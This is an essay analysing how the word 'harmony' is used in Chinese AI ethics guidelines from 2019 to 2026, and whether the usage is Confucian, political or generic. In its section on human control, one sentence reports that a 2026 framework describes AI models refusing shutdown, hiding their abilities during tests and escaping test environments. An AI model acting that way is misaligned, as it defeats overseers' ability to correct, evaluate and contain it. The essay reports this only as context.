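
On 30 November 2026 the AI subcommittee of the national science ethics committee issued guidelines on developing intelligent robots, again for reference only. *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (People's Daily, 2026) lists their five principles as "people-centred, enhancing well-being", human supervision, privacy, fairness and responsibility. Harmony is not one of the five, although robots would seem an obvious subject for human-machine harmony.

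| Date | Document and issuer | Legal force | Where 和谐 occurs | What it does there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms, expert committee | Guidance | Articles 1 and 3(1) | General aim; one clause under human well-being |
| September 2022 | AI industry regulation, Shenzhen legislature | Binding in Shenzhen | Article 63 | First of eight principles, with no specific duty |
| July 2023 | Generative AI measures, internet regulator and six other bodies | Binding | Indirectly, through the core socialist values in Article 4 | One of twelve values, enforced mainly as limits on content |
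| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, Chinese government | Diplomatic proposal | Nowhere | "People-centred" takes its place |
| August 2025 | Draft ethics review measures, MIIT and others | Draft | Article 1 | Part of the purpose |
| March 2026 | Final ethics review measures, ten departments | Binding | Article 1 | Part of the purpose |
| May 2026 | TC260-005, TC260 | Voluntary | Not in the nine principle headings | Human well-being comes first |
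| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, TC260 | Voluntary | Not in the five principles | "People-centred" is a guiding idea |
| November 2026 | Robot ethics guidelines, national science ethics subcommittee | Voluntary | Not in the five principle headings | "People-centred" comes first |

### Human control and the machine as a tool

Chinese officials are still interested in how people and machines should live together. In a keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi asked how humans should get along with machines when machines begin to think. The speech does not contain the word 和谐 ("harmony"). Xi called instead for people-centred AI that does good, and said that AI should be a "trusted tool" of humanity.

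Xi then used the clause 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which also appears word for word in the 2021 Ethical Norms, the 2023 Initiative and Framework 3.0. The clause describes a relation in which humans command and AI obeys, whereas harmony leaves room for a more mutual one. The two are compatible, since the 2021 norms contain both, but drafters have repeated the clause on control and mostly dropped the one on harmony.

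Recent progress in AI helps explain why control has become more urgent. Framework 3.0 describes models that refused to shut down, concealed their abilities during tests or broke out of their test environments. But this progress cannot have started harmony's decline, because the expert committee demoted the principle in 2021, before chatbots became widely used.

The newer documents also treat closeness between people and machines as a risk, although a harmonious relation with a machine could in principle include companionship. Framework 3.0 warns that robots designed to seem human may lead to emotional dependence and manipulation. According to Jiang and Shi, TC260-005 describes AI as "a tool to assist real life" and tells users not to let it replace relationships with other people.

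The older phrase still appears in commentary. In June 2026 the editors of *Hongqi Wengao* (2026), a Party theory journal, introduced three essays on AI by calling for "harmonious coexistence between humans and machines" (人机和谐共生) and the common well-being of humanity. In the first essay, Yang Jianlei insists that AI is a tool of production without consciousness or moral responsibility, and rejects the idea that it is "digital life". This differs sharply from Yi Zeng's vision of humans and living AI with duties to each other, although the editors' phrase would suit either view.

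Xi's speech also shows that the idea of harmony can outlast the word, at least between countries. Like the classical writers, he drew on music, using the saying that a single string makes no music to argue that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. He also called for 和衷共济 (pulling together), which Zeng had quoted in 2020 to explain harmonious AI, but he applied the phrase to governments rather than machines.

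## Is the wording Confucian, political or neither?

### The Confucian reading

Fung and Etienne (2021) make the boldest claim for a Confucian origin in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*. They compared the national principles with seven requirements that a European Union expert group had published about two months earlier. In their account, the Chinese committee wrote about the good of the community because Confucian government means rule for the people by capable and virtuous leaders, while the European group wrote about protecting individuals from harm because of Europe's history of the Enlightenment and totalitarianism. Fung and Etienne write that the Chinese emphasis is "explicitly informed" by Confucian harmony, which they describe as a balance reached by controlling extreme passions to avoid conflict.

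The wording is not explicitly Confucian, because the committee named no Confucian thinker, book or saying in either language. The influence could still be implicit, but the content only loosely matches the Confucian idea of harmony. In Yan Ying's story, the duke's courtier avoids conflict, and Yan Ying denies that this is harmony.

Fung and Etienne also quote the phrase "a high sense of social responsibility and self-discipline", from the sixth principle, as an example of what harmony requires of individuals. The phrase has a more ordinary explanation as regulatory jargon, though it can also be read as a Confucian virtue. In May 2019 an alliance of Chinese AI companies and universities drafted a "joint pledge" on self-discipline, and New America observed that this term fitted broader trends in Chinese digital governance.

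They also argue that China's principles are softer than Europe's because they describe an ideal to approach rather than conditions to meet. In Europe, they write, AI must be fair, whereas under the Chinese principles developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". That phrase appears only in the official English version by the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, not in the Chinese. Their contrast over transparency is better supported, because the translation that New America published from the Chinese also calls for continuous improvement in transparency, which is softer than a fixed requirement.

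The Chinese principles' lack of binding force is poor evidence that they are Confucian, because the European requirements were not binding either. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues surveyed AI principles from several countries eleven days after the Chinese committee published its own, and found that almost none had the force of law.

Two further details count against Fung and Etienne's cultural explanation. They say the Chinese approach deals with what AI is doing now rather than what it might become, but the eighth principle calls for research into the risks of more advanced AI. They also note that the Japanese, who share much of the Confucian and Buddhist heritage, trust their government less than people in many EU countries do. That heritage evidently does not produce the same attitude to authority everywhere, so it cannot fully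 explain China's.

Gal, who reported Yi Zeng's explanation of symbiosis, argues more carefully that most AI principles are universal, at least in theory, but that harmony as applied to ethics is "unique to China". This is probably too strong as a claim about the idea, since Zeng himself has compared it with Japanese and African concepts. It is easier to defend as a claim about the word's prominence in official documents. Gal added that harmony was still being discussed and had no practical role, whereas the authorities were already suspending or banning services that broke privacy rules. That assessment still holds, as the 2026 ethics review criteria omit harmony.

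Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, offers a reason why a Marxist state might want Confucian language. Bell calls China's mainstream political culture "Confucian Communism", meaning that the system is officially Marxist but increasingly seeks legitimacy from Confucian values. The essay does not discuss the 2019 texts, and much of it is about what ought to happen, so it makes Confucian borrowing plausible but does not show that the drafters borrowed.

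Bell's examples also show what a Confucian might want from AI. A self-driving car is welcome because it frees people to talk to their families on the way. A robot carer is welcome if it gives an elderly person more time with loved ones, though designers might make it ugly to discourage attachment to it. In these examples the harmony is between people, and the machine only helps. The national principle gives AI a similar purpose, but its phrase "human-machine harmony" makes the machine one of the parties, which Bell's Confucian would find rather odd.

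### The political reading

Hine and Floridi connect harmony with social stability and read the first national principle as a call to balance stability against innovation. Their argument from the parts of the character 谐 does not support this reading, because the *Shuowen jiezi*, a Chinese dictionary from about 100 CE, explains the "all" element as indicating the character's sound.

The wording of the principle gives more support to the political reading, because the committee put the security of society under the heading of harmony. However, the committee listed security alongside human-machine harmony and did not say that harmony consists of security.

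The document uses more clearly political vocabulary elsewhere. The preamble calls for building a "community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体), the main slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy. The third principle calls for green, coordinated and shared development, which are three of the five "development concepts" the Party adopted in 2015. The drafters plainly knew the Party's language and would have known that harmony was one of its core values. But so would almost anyone who writes official documents in China, so this does not show that they chose the word because it was a Party value.

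Hine and Floridi's more serious argument is that the principle is vague. It requires AI to conform to "human values", which assumes either that all people share the same values or that "humanity" means those who support the Party. They argue that such "nebulous values" give the Party considerable latitude to decide what the principles mean. They point to the surveillance and detention of Uighurs and other minorities, which they say no interpretation of human values could justify.

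This is a strong objection to "human values", but it applies less to harmony. Hine and Floridi also call the "American values" in the first Trump administration's AI documents nebulous, so vagueness is not specific to the Party. And the latitude that vague wording gives officials is of little use in a document without legal force. Officials who want to suppress a chatbot's answer can cite binding rules that name the forbidden content.

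Hine and Floridi treat the Confucian element as more than a cover. They describe a Confucian society as one in which the government sets out a vision of harmony and others follow it, as a family follows a father, and they see this in China's paternalistic rules for algorithms. They also use the tradition as a standard for judging the Party, quoting the *Analects* on harmony without sameness and Mencius on replacing a ruler who endangers the state to argue that the Party would serve harmony better by tolerating dissent.

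The evidence offered for Confucian influence is weak because it mostly shows that the rules resemble Confucian ideas. A Leninist party has its own reasons to guide society from above, and would probably write paternalistic rules without any Confucian influence.

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, gives human-machine harmony a more sinister meaning. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for stronger "public opinion guidance", and MERICS suggests that the phrase, read alongside that plan, may indicate an intention to prepare society for more monitoring by AI. MERICS is right to be tentative, because different bodies wrote the two documents two years apart and the first principle mentions neither public opinion nor monitoring.

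MERICS is more convincing on practice. It found a large gap between China's ethical principles and their enforcement. Other countries have one too, but MERICS considers China's particularly pronounced because the Party relies on AI to govern in a way that puts political security above individual rights. Companies that publish ethical pledges also sell the police facial recognition and tools for analysing ethnic minorities. Megvii, which had an executive on the national committee, set up its own AI ethics committee, and one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined.

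Yet MERICS also concluded that genuine concern for AI ethics coexists with mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. Chinese companies had studied privacy protection and defences against attacks on AI systems well before the government took much interest. In a 2019 survey, more than 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. A visitor also sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over its face-scanning gates and won. That lawsuit is closer to Yan Ying's idea of harmony than anything in the principles, because someone's objection helped to correct a decision.

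The surveillance is a good reason to distrust official promises about AI, but it is weak evidence of what the drafters meant by harmony, because the same gap between promises and practice would exist if the list had begun with fairness.

### Ordinary wording, or one scientist's idea

In early commentary on China's AI principles, Daly and colleagues called the wording of the industry alliance's joint pledge "fairly generic", and New America called its contents "relatively general". Neither said this about the national principles. Daly and colleagues described those without mentioning harmony, though they picked out "agile governance" as possibly new. They also reported the Beijing AI Principles' warning about a "malicious AI race" without mentioning that it appears under the heading "Harmony and Cooperation".

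One of them, Li Hui, regularly helped to draw up Chinese government plans for AI, so they probably didn't omit harmony because they were unfamiliar with China. They may have taken it for a pleasantry. Still, an omission from a two-page summary is weak evidence, and they warned that principles that look alike may rest on different philosophies.

If harmony were the natural way for Chinese authors to think about AI, it should be prominent in the scholarship they write for each other. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) reviewed 262 articles from Chinese social science journals, most of them published in 2020. Privacy was the most common concern (99 articles), followed by equality (95) and threats to human agency (88). Zhu concluded that Chinese scholars mostly share the concerns of their foreign counterparts.

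The guidelines that these authors cited are also revealing. Of the 110 articles that referred to any:

- 43 cited the EU's data protection law
- 40 cited the EU's ethics guidelines for AI
- 37 cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction
- 21 cited China's national principles

Zhu did not count references to Confucius, so the review does not show how common they were. In the work Zhu reviewed, scholars appealed to tradition mainly in debates about future AI that might count as a moral agent. Some scholars insisted on keeping humans at the centre, while others argued that China's heritage supports a different relation between people and machines.

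Song Bing takes the latter view in an essay for Noema, arguing that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above the rest of nature. But Song reports that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed by AI, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family duties central to their ethics. Song adds that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in industrializing China. The first national principle is much closer to that outlook than to the three traditions.

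Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, sees more Confucianism in official texts. Di Toro does not examine the 2019 principles, but finds "many references to Confucian thought" in the same committee's 2021 Ethical Norms, citing harmony, "human–computer harmony and friendliness", and self-reflection (自省) as examples.

The first two examples count as one, since both depend on the word 和谐. Self-reflection is a better example because Confucius uses the term in *Analects* 4.17, although it is also ordinary modern Chinese. Di Toro argues that human-machine harmony is consistent with what the *Analects* says about harmony without sameness. That may well be true, but it wouldn't show that the idea came from the *Analects*.

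Di Toro also notes that Chinese writers on AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, and that Daoists and Buddhists value harmony too. "Confucian" may therefore be too narrow a label even for a reading based on tradition. Di Toro takes the article's title from *Analects* 2.12 and ends by asking whether AI could ever develop into the kind of moral being Confucius meant. Xi's description of AI as a "trusted tool" leaves little room for that possibility in official policy.

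*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis on Chinese and European scholarship, summarizes earlier Chinese research and lists "harmony and cooperation" among the proposals that Chinese scholars add to those they share with Europeans. The list also includes openness and sharing, long-term planning and careful use. Jiang sorts the items into research, governance and use, the same three groups as in the Beijing AI Principles, and the items closely match that document's headings. The scholars probably took the phrase from the document, so its appearance in their work is not independent evidence of a cultural preference for harmony.

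The scientist Zeng had a large influence on the Beijing text. In a 2019 interview that Zhu quotes, he called human-centred AI principles "somewhat short-sighted" because they may misrepresent the relation between humanity and nature, and because future AI might become conscious or a moral agent. A researcher could hold these views without having read Confucius. Zeng later connected them to Confucian harmony, so his idea mixes philosophy with forecasts about technology. MERICS reads too much into the Beijing text when it finds harmony between humans and machines there, because the text applies the word to institutions and countries.

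### Four tests

Four tests help distinguish these readings: which sources the documents cite, what the drafters said, whether harmony leaves room for disagreement, and whether it changed any rules.

| Test | National principles | Beijing AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited | No classical source; Xi's "shared future" slogan in the preamble | No classical source; the same slogan in the preamble; "Optimizing Symbiosis" named as a philosophy without explanation |
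| Drafters' testimony | Very little on harmony; Zeng's one remark fits the text badly | The lead drafter links symbiosis to Chinese philosophy |
| Room for disagreement | Respect for other countries' practices; a role for the public in governance; no role for objectors | Cooperation across fields and regions; no role for objectors |
| Effect on operative rules | Shenzhen made the heading law but attached no duty to it | No known rule derives from the harmony heading |

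The lack of classical sources rules out an explicit Confucian basis but not an implicit one, since short lists of principles seldom cite anyone. However, the slogan in both preambles shows that the drafters were willing to use recognizable political language. They could just as easily have added a phrase from the *Analects*, such as "harmony without sameness", which Xi had been quoting for years.

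Testimony is the best evidence that the wording has a philosophical origin, and it is much stronger for the Beijing text than for the national principles. Even for the Beijing text, it explains "symbiosis" better than it explains the heading. For the national principles, there is little evidence beyond Zeng's seat on the committee.

Both documents make less room for disagreement than the classical idea of harmony does. The seventh national principle includes "full respect" for how each country governs AI, which protects differences between states, as Xi's speech at UNESCO did. But neither document gives anyone inside China the job of telling the authorities that they are wrong. A list of AI principles may be an unlikely place for such a role, but the committee also did not connect harmony with the right to refuse AI services that it gave users in 2021, so it does not seem to have thought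 that harmony depends on people being able to say no.

The rules regulators have written count against the strongest version of the political reading. If the authorities had wanted harmony in the AI principles as an instrument of control, regulators would presumably have used it. They relied instead on lists of prohibited content and on the core socialist values, which would have been available to them without either 2019 document. The rules also count against the Confucian reading, because none requires a developer or an official to balance opposing views in the name of harmony.

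### Why origin and use can differ

A drafter's source for a word does not determine how officials later use it. Even if Zeng proposed harmony to the national committee with Confucius in mind, the other members and the ministry would still have had to accept it, which would have been easy because the word was on the Party's own list of values. Once it was published, an official could take it to mean stability, whatever Zeng had intended. Alternatively, a drafter may have taken the word from the Party's vocabulary, with foreign scholars adding the Confucian interpretation later. These two origins are hard to tell apart because the Party often quotes the classics.

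According to Zhu, Zeng, a member of the expert group for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as one of its core values. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved. Other representatives would not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind", so the final text uses the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

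Zhu does not give their reasons, but they rejected Zeng's word together with Xi's slogan, which suggests that they took both for Chinese political language. They had less trouble with the idea itself. The recommendation that all 193 member states adopted still says that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment.
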